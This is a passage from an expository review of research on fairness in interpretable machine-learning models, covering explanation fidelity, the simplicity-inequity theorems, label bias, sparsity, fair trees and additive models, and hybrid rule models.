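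People who gave the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of the recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override recommendations when they saw gendered words than when they saw job-related ones. But they overrode correct recommendations as well as incorrect ones. The gap between women and men narrowed because people changed more of the "teacher" labels on women's biographies, whether or not the women were teachers.

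The narrower gap still has some value, since people may reasonably care how mistakes are distributed. But the gap narrowed only when the model used words that look suspicious. When it used job-related words, people relied more on the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap widened. The study highlighted words in single biographies, so people who could inspect the full list of weights might have behaved differently.

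Research on other tasks is also mixed. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Explanations often failed to help people rely on the advice only when it was right, and sometimes made them worse at this. In some studies, people given explanations did outperform both the AI and unaided people. However, according to the review, people's results can also improve because they blindly trust an accurate system.

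### What researchers claim for explanations

Much of the literature is more optimistic than these experiments justify. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined 175 articles, mostly found through a search in September 2022, and sorted their claims into seven types. Explainable AI, which in their definition includes interpretable models, supposedly:

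- helps to achieve fairness in general
- lets people report on a model's fairness by formal measures
- lets them find the sources of unfairness
- lets them reduce it
- informs their judgement of whether a model is fair
- makes people see a model as fairer
- lets people apply their own ideas of fairness

Deck and colleagues find many of these claims vague, poorly grounded in ethics or beyond what the methods can do. For example, some articles treat a low weight on a sensitive attribute as proof of statistical parity. A low weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity, because other features can act as proxies for the attribute and base rates can differ between groups. Using a sensitive attribute can even help a disadvantaged group. If poorer students can't afford to retake an admissions test, the same score may mean something different for them, and a model that takes income into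 account can judge them more accurately.

Deck and colleagues also question why anyone should want explanations to make a model seem fairer. In research they cite, people's fairness ratings depended mainly on whether the decision was favourable, and explanations could raise perceived fairness even when the scenario suggested that the model was unfair. They argue that people should instead see a model as fair only if it is. They accept that interpretable models may have an advantage in revealing how a decision is made, which post-hoc explanations show only indirectly. Their criticism therefore weakens the case that readable models help to equalise outcomes more than the case that they contribute to a fair procedure.

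### Explanations that mislead

Post-hoc explanations are approximations, so they can accidentally or deliberately make an unfair model look fair. Datta and colleagues point out that people harmed this way also could not use the explanation to contest the decision. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that companies have an incentive to choose the explanations least likely to reveal unfairness, because these attract fewer complaints.

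Approximations can also be worse for some groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's predictions match those of the black box. They tested four explanation methods on data about income, law students, intensive care patients and defendants. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Training methods that gave more weight to poorly matched groups reduced these gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them.

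Such gaps affect how fair the black box appears. Let B be the black box and E a simple model that imitates it. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

(parity gap of E) − (parity gap of B) = (mean of E − B in group 1) − (mean of E − B in group 0)

The parity gap here is the rate of positive predictions in group 1 minus the rate in group 0. Suppose the black box approves 50% of men and 30% of women, and the simple model makes the same decisions except that it approves another 10% of all the women. The gap then appears to be 10 points instead of 20. If women are a fifth of the applicants, the simple model still matches the black box in 98% of cases, so its average fidelity would not reveal the problem.

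An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is perfectly faithful for every group. But not everyone may be able to use it equally well. A score sheet could be exact for every applicant and still help mainly those who are comfortable with numbers. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls for "epistemic fairness", an equal ability in all groups to understand explanations and act on them, and notes that no existing metric measures it.

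### What reading finds and what measurement finds

People who read a model are most likely to find unfairness when it is visible in a single line and conflicts with something they already believe. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) trained a logistic regression to predict high-risk labels in the COMPAS data. Its coefficients showed that being under 25 and being African American raised the chance of that label most. Anyone who knows how to read coefficients can see this and would probably want to investigate. But Alikhademi and colleagues warn that readers could easily overlook proxies or unbalanced data.

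Finding those faults requires measurement, as it did for the unequal error rates of the age-only rule for defendants. But measurement can also miss faults, such as the asthma pattern. Patients with asthma in the data died less often, so a model that predicted this could pass a calibration test for them. After an expert corrected the asthma term, the model would overestimate their deaths in the same data and could fail the test. Auditors who looked only at past outcomes might therefore prefer the uncorrected model, which would send these patients home.

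## Why simplifying a model can hurt a disadvantaged group

To make a model short enough to read, a developer has to leave information out, which may hurt one group more than another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain assumptions any simple rule for choosing people has a more complicated alternative that chooses better-qualified people and more members of a disadvantaged group. They also prove that simplifying a rule creates a reason to discriminate that did not exist before.

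### A college that stops reading essays

One of their examples is a college that drops the admissions essay. Suppose 100 applicants come from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D, whose schools have less money. Sixty of the A applicants and 30 of the D applicants write strong essays. For simplicity, an applicant's quality is 1 with a strong essay and 0 with a weak one.

If the college doesn't read the essays, it can't tell the applicants apart. Everyone gets the average score of 90/200 = 0.45, and the college has to draw lots. The table compares this with three other rules.

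| Rule | Average quality, 30 places | D's share, 30 places | Average quality, 100 places | D's share, 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% | 0.45 | 50% |
| The 30 strong D applicants first, then lots | 1.00 | 100% | 0.55 | 59% |
| Simple score plus group membership | 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Strong essays first, whatever the group | 1.00 | 33% | 0.90 | 36% |

Admitting the 30 strong D applicants first is better on both counts than drawing lots, unless the college admits everyone. The simple rule hurt these applicants most because it took away their only chance to show how good they were.

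If the college instead adds group membership to its simple score, applicants from group A score 0.60 and those from group D score 0.30. A college that cares only about quality will then fill all its places from group A, even though a strong essay is worth the same from either group. Knowing an applicant's group would not help a college that reads the essays.

However, going back to reading the essays does not help group D as a whole, because its share of 100 places falls from 50% to 36%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same in a more detailed example, where ranking people by their true quality gives D a smaller share than the simple rule does at some admission rates. They claim only that some other rule beats the simple one on both quality and D's share, and in the essay example that rule has to favour D applicants openly. D applicants make up a third of the strong applicants and 64%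 of the weak ones, so a college that ignores group membership can raise quality only by lowering D's share.

### The two theorems

In the general model, each applicant has a list of features x, a group (A or D) and a true quality f(x). Quality depends on the features alone, so two people with the same features are equally good whatever their group. Let μ(x, A) be the fraction of all applicants who belong to A and have the features x. Group D is disadvantaged if, whenever f(x) > f(x′),

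μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

In other words, the better the features, the higher the ratio of A applicants to D applicants. In the example, the ratio is 60/30 = 2 for strong essays and 40/70 = 0.57 for weak ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that every combination of features and group occurs, and that no two sets of applicants have the same average quality by coincidence.

A simplified rule sorts applicants into cells and scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average quality. Each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, and at least one cell mixes people of different quality. Dropping features produces such cells, as does using a decision tree. For example, a branch for people under 25 with no prior offences fixes two features and leaves the others open.

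The college admits the fraction r of applicants with the highest scores. Efficiency, V(r), is the average quality of the people it admits, and equity, W(r), is the share of them who belong to D.

**Simple rules can be improved.** For every simple rule g there is a rule h such that, for every r,

V_h(r) ≥ V_g(r) and W_h(r) ≥ W_g(r)

and for at least one r both are strictly greater.

**Simplification creates a reason to discriminate.** If a rule ignores group membership and at least one of its cells contains people of different quality, splitting each cell by group raises efficiency at some admission rates and never lowers it at any rate. The same split reduces equity at some admission rates and never improves it.

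### How the proofs work

To improve a simple rule, Kleinberg and Mullainathan look for people whom it scores wrongly. Suppose a cell contains people of different quality and does not determine which group they belong to. Both groups then appear in it with the same combinations of features, so some of its best applicants belong to D. The new rule takes a few of these D applicants out of the cell and scores them at their true quality, which is above the cell's average. They move up the ranking, raising both the average quality and D's share among the people admitted early. Because only a few are removed, the cell's average barely changes, and the rest of the cell keeps its place in the ranking.

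The harder case is a rule whose mixed cells each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under such a rule, A applicants with some combination of features must score higher than D applicants with the same features. Since these applicants have the same true quality, at least one of the two scores is wrong. If the true quality is at least as high as the A score, the new rule moves some D applicants up. If it is no higher than the D score, the rule moves some A applicants down. If it lies in between, the rule gives some people from each group their true score. Each correction makes the ranking more accurate and helps D.

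The proof about discrimination is shorter. In any cell that mixes people of different quality, the disadvantage condition implies that the A applicants are better on average than the D applicants. Splitting the cell by group therefore moves the A applicants up and the D applicants down.

In extreme cases, group membership can predict who is qualified better than a feature that matters for the job. Suppose a job requires at least two of three skills. Each A applicant has each skill with a probability of 90%, each D applicant with a probability of 10%, and the groups are equally large. An employer who can check only one thing and hires half of the applicants gets the most qualified hires by checking group membership. Of the A applicants, 97.2% are qualified, compared with 91.0% of the applicants who have a given skill. These numbers are invented, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the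 same happens whenever the groups differ enough.

As a real parallel, they cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. After the laws took effect, racial disparities in callbacks grew. One interpretation is that employers used race to guess who had a record. An algorithm's developer has more control and can leave race out of the model's inputs, but the model may still use proxies for race.

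### Which real models the theorems cover

The better rule often has to use group membership, as in the essay example. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this partly by noting that the groups need not be legally protected. A college may be free to favour applicants from poor areas, for instance. They add that anyone deciding whether to ban the use of a characteristic should know the ban's drawbacks. But a US lender could not lawfully raise the scores of women or black applicants in this way, so lenders may be unable to use the improved rule.

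Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) prove in *Algorithm Design* that if a designer can use group identity, excluding any other informative input is always a mistake. Otherwise, whether to ban an input generally depends on how the designer weighs fairness against accuracy.

The definition of disadvantage also requires more than a lower average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where A applicants have an average quality of 0.182 and D applicants 0.174, but D has more of the very best applicants. A simple rule that uses the group and one of the two features ranks D applicants above A applicants with the same value of that feature. No other rule improves on it in both respects, and including the group helps D. Real groups may well differ in this uneven way.

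The rule list that CORELS found for Broward County does not quite fit the definition of a simple rule, because its last cell is "everyone else". But Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a more general version of their result that covers any rule that ignores the group and mixes people of different quality, whatever the shape of its cells. That version would apply to the list if a court ranked people by the average risk in each cell and the other assumptions held. Under the same conditions, it would also apply to a very short point score such as RiskSLIM's for Kentucky, which returns only four risks and so sorts everyone into four cells.

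Unlike short lists and trees, additive models with detailed curves can give almost everyone a different score, so they hardly average people together. They simplify by ruling out most interactions between features, and a score need not equal the average quality of the people who get it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models, whose scores also need not equal that average. The theorems are therefore a stronger argument against short lists and trees than against explainable boosting machines.

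Finally, the improved rule relies on knowing applicants' true quality, which a developer can only estimate. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, or 2,048 with two groups. If the 6,217 people in a Broward County training set were spread evenly over those 2,048 combinations, each would have about three people, too few for a reliable average. The estimates would be worst for small groups. A complex model trained on little data can therefore be less accurate than a simple one, and a developer who tried to correct the simple rule might rank the wrong people higher.

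### When the recorded outcome is biased

The theorems also assume that f is the quality that matters and that it treats both groups alike. In practice, models learn from recorded outcomes such as arrests or medical bills. If the records are biased, a more complex model may only reproduce the bias more precisely.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, work out when leaving a feature out helps. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the feature in question and X all the other inputs. If the prediction is linear in Z, then omitting Z gives predictions of Y that are at least as good whenever

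sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

This means that among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is associated with a higher rate of the recorded outcome but a lower rate of the true one, or the reverse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences for the same number of arrests, so they may be less likely to offend again, yet they are more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests, with area as an input, will rate this person as the higher risk.

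Nobody can observe all offences, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated them for 25,918 real felony arrests. If people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people, a model that used age and past arrests did better than one that also used the area. If they were sufficiently more likely to offend, the model with the area did better. The choice of model therefore depends on an assumption that arrest data cannot confirm.

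For health care, the researchers could measure the outcome that mattered, which was patients' later health. Some US health systems offer extra care to the patients with the highest predicted medical costs, but white patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of real patient records. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more black patients.

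A model with 128 inputs is too large to read at a glance, so this supports choosing inputs carefully rather than making models as short as possible. It also doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan, because both models had the wrong prediction target.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar result for more readable models. The researchers added bias against women to past admissions decisions and trained models on them. Models that used a rubric of readable items hardly reproduced the bias and selected more women than black-box models did. Even a few randomly chosen items kept the measured bias near zero, but using more items produced a better group of students. However, when the researchers made the decisions favour characteristics that correlate with being male, low measured bias no longer guaranteed protection for women.

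*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) describes both risks. A model that is too simple may not fit both groups well, while a complex one trained on biased hiring decisions may detect gender from combinations of words in a CV. Which risk is greater depends on the data, so a developer cannot determine it by counting the model's parts.

### How sparsity narrows the choice of models

Langlade and colleagues study the cost of sparsity on real data, without assuming that anyone knows the true quality. They use their two-step method to find how fair or unfair a model can be if it has to be both short and nearly as accurate as the best one. The second step is to solve

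minimise (rate of positive predictions in group 1) − (rate in group 2)

subject to: h has at most α non-zero parts, and L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

L is the share of mistakes, and h* is the most accurate model of any length. Maximising the same difference gives the other end of the range of parity gaps. Reducing α removes models without adding any, so the range can only narrow or stay the same. Finding out how much it narrows and whether it still includes zero requires data.

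The researchers used three datasets: US census records of 32,561 people, used to predict whether income exceeded $50,000; records of 29,986 credit card customers in Taiwan; and the COMPAS data on 7,214 people from Broward County. They drew five random training samples of 500 people from each dataset. They set the margin ε as a percentage of the difference in error rate between the best model and one that always predicts the more common outcome. For example, if the best model is wrong for 30% of people and the constant prediction for 45%, the "20% set" contains all models that are wrong for at most 33%.

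On the COMPAS data, every point score in the 1% set had at least 14 non-zero coefficients, while some in the 20% set had only five, counting the threshold as a coefficient. But among the five-coefficient scores, even the one most favourable to African-American defendants predicted reoffending for them 18.7 percentage points more often than for everyone else, averaged over the five samples. Some of this gap reflects the recorded outcomes. In ProPublica's data, black defendants were arrested again about 12 percentage points more often than white defendants, so even a perfect prediction of new arrests would have shown a gap.

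The researchers found the same pattern in true positive rates, which are measured only among people who did reoffend. The average minimum gap was above zero for scores with up to six coefficients. When they trained on 4,000 people, it was above zero at every length and larger for shorter scores, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of small samples. The longest scores also had a gap, which means that sparsity made it worse but was not its only cause.

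The results for credit cards are weaker. The table gives the range of parity gaps for point scores, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the five samples in brackets. A negative number means the score predicts default more often for women.

| Rashomon set | Up to 15 coefficients | Up to 9 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 (± 6.0) to +5.9 (± 9.9) | No such score |
| 5% | −18.5 (± 6.2) to +7.7 (± 9.4) | −9.8 (± 6.8) to −1.7 (± 11.0) |
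| 10% | −21.5 (± 5.7) to +12.0 (± 7.7) | −12.4 (± 6.3) to −0.9 (± 10.8) |
| 20% | −23.6 (± 4.8) to +13.7 (± 7.2) | −17.6 (± 6.7) to +5.3 (± 5.7) |

With nine coefficients, both ends of the range are negative on average in the 5% and 10% sets. Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" for such scores, but their standard deviations contradict this. If five numbers average −0.9 and none is above zero, their standard deviation can't be more than about 2, but here it is 10.8. So in at least one sample, the 10% set contained a nine-coefficient score that predicted default more often for men. The same reasoning applies to the 5% set. The solver certifies the ends of the range for each sample of 500 people, but not the sign of their average or what would happen among all customers.

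The table also shows that sparsity removes models at both ends of the range of gaps. In the 10% set, the score least favourable to women has a gap of 21.5 points with 15 coefficients but only 12.4 with nine. A bank that never checks for fairness might therefore do less harm with a shorter score. Sparsity is a disadvantage for a bank that looks for the fairest accurate model, because it leaves fewer models to choose from.

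On the census data, judging by the averages, every point score in the 20% set with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted a high income more often for men than for women. Some of these short scores still had a higher true positive rate for women, since the minimum gap in that rate stayed below zero. Langlade and colleagues suggest that an employer could defend the parity gap as a business necessity if the law required very sparse models. But the transparency requirement they cite, in the EU's AI Act, does not limit the number of coefficients, so an employer would have to explain why a slightly longer score would not be adequate.

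An employer who could use another kind of model would find this defence even harder to make. On the credit card data, decision diagrams with only four decision points had average gaps from −27.2 to +18.1 points even in the 1% set, so some accurate models favoured men and others favoured women. On the COMPAS data, Langlade and colleagues found that shortening the diagrams changed the range much less than shortening the point scores did. But each decision point in these diagrams is a weighted sum of many features, about as complicated as a whole point score, so a diagram with four of them is much harder to read than its size suggests.

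## Training a model to be both interpretable and fair

An algorithm that searches only for a short, accurate model will not favor a fair one, even if a fair model exists that is almost as accurate. Developers therefore have to address fairness explicitly, by changing the data before training, limiting unfairness during training, or adjusting the predictions afterwards. Limits during training suit interpretable models best, because the model people read is still the one that produces the final predictions.

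### A fairness limit for decision trees

*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) trains small trees by solving an integer program, as SLIM does for point scores. 0-or-1 variables record the question at each node and the label given if a path ends there. Other variables record the path of each person in the training data. The constraints let a person go right at a node only if their answer is yes, and left only if it is no. The program maximises the number of people whose path ends at the correct label.

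To add statistical parity, let ŷᵢ be 1 if person i's path ends at the positive label and 0 otherwise, and let n₀ and n₁ be the sizes of the two groups. The program then has to satisfy

−δ ≤ (1/n₀) Σ ŷᵢ (over group 0) − (1/n₁) Σ ŷᵢ (over group 1) ≤ δ

where δ is the largest gap the developer allows. If 200 of 400 men get the positive label and δ is 0.05, then between 45 and 55 of 100 women must get it. With more than two groups, the program needs one such constraint for every pair.

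Standard software can handle this constraint because it is linear. The group sizes are known before training, so the program only adds up variables. Equal opportunity takes the same form, with the sums restricted to people whose true outcome is positive. Jo and colleagues also compare racial groups only among defendants with the same number of prior crimes. Equal predictive values would be harder to require because the program would have to divide by the number of positive predictions, which depends on the tree.

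An older method by some of the same researchers instead adds a penalty for unfairness to the objective. Unlike a constraint, a penalty discourages a gap without guaranteeing any particular limit, so the developer has to try different penalties and check the results. Even a constraint guarantees the limit only on the training data.

The program is large because it tracks each person's path through the tree. A tree with two levels of questions needs 21 path variables per person, and a tree with three levels needs 45. With 4,629 people in each COMPAS training set, the total is about 97,000 variables for two levels and 208,000 for three. Jo and colleagues limited each run to three hours, and the runs for three-level trees did not finish.

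### What the fair trees cost in accuracy

To compare trees with other models, Jo and colleagues propose a measure called decision complexity, the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. They count all the nodes in a tree, the features in a logistic regression, and the connections in a neural network.

| Model | COMPAS | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
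| Tree with two levels of questions | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tree with three levels of questions | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Ordinary decision tree (CART) | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

The measure separates very small models from very large ones but is unreliable for models in between. On the COMPAS data, the neural network scores as slightly simpler than the CART tree. Yet a person can follow one case through the tree's 779 nodes by answering a handful of questions, and can't do anything similar with the network's 700 connection weights. Jo and colleagues therefore assess separately how easily a person can work through each model, and they rank the tree above the network on that criterion.

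They compared the fair trees with more complex models that had been adjusted for fairness by other methods. At the same level of disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new cases. They call this gap the "price of interpretability". It varied by data set. A random forest was about 6 points more accurate than the two-level tree on the German credit data, and a neural network was perhaps 3 points more accurate on COMPAS.

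Readability may not account for all of the 4.2 points. Some of the searches did not finish, and on the census data the fair trees were trained on 2,700 people, while most of the other models were trained on over 22,000. The average also leaves out the lowest disparities, which the trees reached consistently and the other methods rarely did.

However, a tree that gives everyone the same label satisfies statistical parity perfectly, even though it does not distinguish between people. On COMPAS, the fair trees' accuracy ranged from 55% to 68%, and predicting "no" for everyone would be right for about 54% of people. At the strictest limits on disparity, the program may therefore have achieved parity by giving up most of the trees' ability to predict.

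### A fairness limit for additive models

In an additive model, a developer can limit how much each curve reveals about a person's group. Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification*, do this in three steps:

1. Train boosted trees with a single question each, which divide every feature into bins.
2. Merge neighbouring bins so that the feature predicts the outcome as well as possible without revealing too much about race.
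3. Fit a logistic regression with one coefficient for each merged bin.

The result is a set of step-shaped curves. To measure how well a feature separates two sets of people, Pangia and colleagues use its information value, a standard quantity in credit scoring:

IV = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

To predict the outcome, the algorithm maximizes IV, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of all positive and all negative cases that fall into bin i. As a fairness constraint, IV is also calculated with the protected and reference groups in place of the positive and negative cases, and this second value must not exceed a limit ε.

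Suppose a feature has three bins that contain 20%, 30% and 50% of one group and 40%, 40% and 20% of the other. Its information value for the group is 0.44. Merging the middle and upper bins lowers it to 0.20, while merging the lower and middle bins lowers it only to 0.42. With a limit of 0.2, the algorithm has to merge either the middle and upper bins or all three, which would remove the feature from the model.

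Pangia and colleagues tested the method on simulated credit data and on COMPAS. The ratio in the table compares the two racial groups' positive predictions, as in the 80 percent rule.

| Data | Limit ε | Ratio, training data | Ratio, new cases | AUC, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated credit | 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.818 |
| | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.788 |
| | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.773 |
| COMPAS | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.732 |
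| | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.704 |
| | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.605 |
| | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.590 |

On the credit data, the model passes the 80 percent rule but loses three points of AUC. On COMPAS, no setting passes the rule on new cases, even when the predictions are hardly better than guessing. The sudden drop between the limits of 0.05 and 0.03 probably happened because an important feature had lost most of its bins.

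Unlike the fair trees, the method limits what each feature reveals on its own, so several features that each reveal a little can still add up to a large gap. The developer also can't set the gap directly and has to find a suitable ε by trial. In the COMPAS rows, the ratio fell from 0.80 on the training data to 0.69 on new cases. Any method of this kind can have this problem, so developers need to check fairness on data they didn't train on, as they do with accuracy.

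Researchers have adapted other readable models in the same way. For example, *Fair Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines for Ensuring Equity and Transparency* (Haghighat, Gándara and colleagues, 2024) builds fairness into the choice of points where a spline model's curves bend.

### Repairs that make a model harder to read

Many standard repairs work on any kind of model because they don't change the training algorithm. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026), repairs made before training typically transform both the inputs and the outcomes. One that Jo and colleagues tested, the correlation remover, subtracts the part of each input that the sensitive attribute predicts. If men in the data earn 10,000 more than women on average, it shifts the two groups' incomes until the averages match. A tree trained on the result might split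 applicants by whether their "adjusted income" exceeds 42,000. An applicant can't check this number against a payslip, and two applicants with the same payslip may fall on different sides of the threshold.

Fairness corrections applied after training leave the model readable but change the decisions people receive. Hardt and colleagues' method, for example, gives each group its own threshold and sometimes decides at random between two thresholds. Under the score sheet, 11 points may lead to a rejection, while the actual decision also depends on the applicant's group and a random draw. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) point out in *findr* that lenders change their thresholds as their funds and appetite for risk change, so a correction that equalised the groups at the old threshold may fail at the new one.

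A correction made after training can still be readable. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) proposes one that is a sum of readable terms, so a person can read the model and the correction together.

### Why training may need the sensitive attribute

All these methods require data on who belongs to which group, which Jo and colleagues need to compute their constraint and Pangia and colleagues need to compute their limit. But the finished model doesn't have to take group membership as an input. Pangia and colleagues removed race and gender from the inputs and used race only to decide which bins to merge, so a lender could apply the model without asking anyone's race. *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes* (2023) also uses the sensitive attribute only during training, as part of a penalty.

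The algorithm can detect which inputs act as proxies for the protected attribute, and rely on them less, only if the attribute is kept for training rather than deleted. This is a problem for US lenders, who are often not allowed to collect the data. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) infers the missing attribute from other inputs. The fairness limit then applies to the inferred groups, so the real groups may still be treated unequally where the inference is wrong.

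### Courses for unemployed people in Switzerland

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, show how correcting for fairness can make a model harder to interpret, and what it takes to restore interpretability. They used records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. The goal was to assign each person to a programme, such as a computer course or vocational training, that would maximise the number of months they worked out of the next 31. Fairness meant that the assignments should not depend on sex or nationality.

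The researchers first estimated how each programme would affect each person. They then searched for the best tree with up to three levels of questions about age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. In the table, Cramér's V measures how strongly the assignments are associated with sex and nationality, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Rule | Readable | Estimated months in work | Cramér's V |
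|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | No | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Black box | No | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Black box after repair | No | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree that may use sex and nationality | Yes | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without sex and nationality | Yes | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree trained on repaired data | No | 17.88 | 0.090 |
| The same tree in original units | Yes | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | Yes | 17.87 | 0 |

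Without a repair, the readable trees' outputs were far more strongly associated with sex and nationality than the black box's, even when the trees used neither as an input. This is probably because a tree divides people by a few cut-offs in earnings or education, and both differ between the groups, whereas the black box used separate estimates for each person.

The repair replaces each person's value with their rank within their own group. A Swiss woman who earned more than 40% of Swiss women and a foreign man who earned more than 40% of foreign men get the same adjusted earnings. A tree trained on these ranks is much fairer, but its cut-offs are no longer in francs or years. Bearth and colleagues therefore convert each cut-off back to the original units separately for each group. A split at the 40th percentile of earnings might become 45,000 francs for Swiss men and 25,000 for foreign women.

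The result is readable again, but it consists of four trees, and a caseworker has to know a person's sex and nationality to pick the right one. The repair reduced the association with these attributes, but didn't remove it, by using them openly in every decision. A US lender could not lawfully set different income requirements for women and men. Where many people share the same value, the translated tree also has to split them at random. It might send 80% of the people exactly at a cut-off down one branch and the rest down the other, so those people can't predict their own assignment from the tree.

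Bearth and colleagues correctly conclude that fairness reduced performance only slightly here, but there was little performance to lose. Compared with sending everyone to a computer course, the fair tree is better by about 0.01 months, less than a day, and even the black box is better by only about nine days. The comparison with the caseworkers is less informative than it looks, because three quarters of the people in the data were in no programme, while the computed rules ignore budgets and put everyone in one.

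Even when the average loss is small, some individuals can be affected much more. Compared with the tree that left out sex and nationality, the fair tree left about 90% of people no better or worse off on average. About 5% lost and 5% gained, with the most affected groups losing or gaining around two months of work. The people affected were older and had earned less than the rest, so the change mostly shifted benefits among people with weak job prospects.

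When the researchers repeated the analysis for employment in later months only, the tree that could use sex and nationality was fairer than the one that could not. This suggests that proxies for these attributes did more harm than the attributes themselves.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Many models can be about equally accurate, so a firm that defends its model as a business necessity, or the firm's critics, can search systematically for a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

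Jo and colleagues' program searches for the most accurate tree within a permitted gap, whereas Langlade and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, searches for the smallest gap within a permitted loss of accuracy. Langlade and colleagues' method is closer to the legal question, since the firm is entitled to pursue its business purpose. Suppose a lender's score has a gap of 12 points. If the search finds an equally accurate score with a gap of 3 points, critics can present it as the alternative. If it proves that no equally accurate score has a gap below 11 points, the lender has a defence. Pangia and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gillis and others that also lets auditors find an alternative or show that none exists.

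Such a proof covers only one kind of model, one set of inputs and one dataset, so it is a weak defence if the lender could have used another kind of model. The search also cannot determine how much accuracy a firm should have to give up. Pangia and colleagues call their credit model a less discriminatory alternative although it loses three points of AUC, and a lender might reasonably argue that it serves the purpose less well.

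In 2024, they wrote that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required lenders to do this search. But in a 2026 rule that two lawsuits challenge, the bureau interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in a way that gives lenders no reason to search. The search has a firmer legal basis in employment, because Congress wrote the test, including the question of alternatives, into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Workers can still sue under that law even if an agency stops enforcing it, because an agency can't repeal it.

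### Models that are readable for only some people

Instead of accepting a less accurate model for everyone, a developer can use readable rules for the easy cases and a black box for the rest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues study these hybrid models and give an example for the COMPAS data:

1. If the person has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than 5 prior crimes and is 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
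3. Otherwise, if the person has 1 to 3 prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

The model's coverage is the share of people for whom its rules give a decision. In this example, a 35-year-old with two prior crimes gets a decision that anyone can check, but no rule applies to people under 24. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger and to have longer records, so these rules would probably cover a smaller share of them.

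Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this inequality as the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest coverage:

coverage gap = max over groups (people covered / group size) − min over groups (people covered / group size)

If the rules decide the cases of 70% of white defendants and 45% of black defendants, and the rates for all other groups fall in between, the gap is 0.25. This measure does not depend on what the model predicts. A hybrid model could produce equal results across groups and still provide reasons for only one group's predictions.

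The researchers tested four training methods. Two of them, HyRS and CRL, improve the rules by trial and error after the black box is trained. The other two extend CORELS and use branch and bound, one choosing the rules before the black box is trained and the other afterwards. The researchers used the COMPAS records, 48,842 census records on income, and 208,358 survey records on employment, and defined groups by age, gender and race. For each method and data set, they chose ten settings that produce different levels of coverage. They trained 1,001 models per setting, one on the original training data and 1,000 on resampled versions, and kept the distinct models that were nearly as accurate as the reference model.

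The coverage gaps were substantial almost everywhere and close to 1.0 in several cases, where the rules decided the outcome for nearly everyone in one group and almost no one in another. When HyRS was trained on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than defendants from other racial groups.

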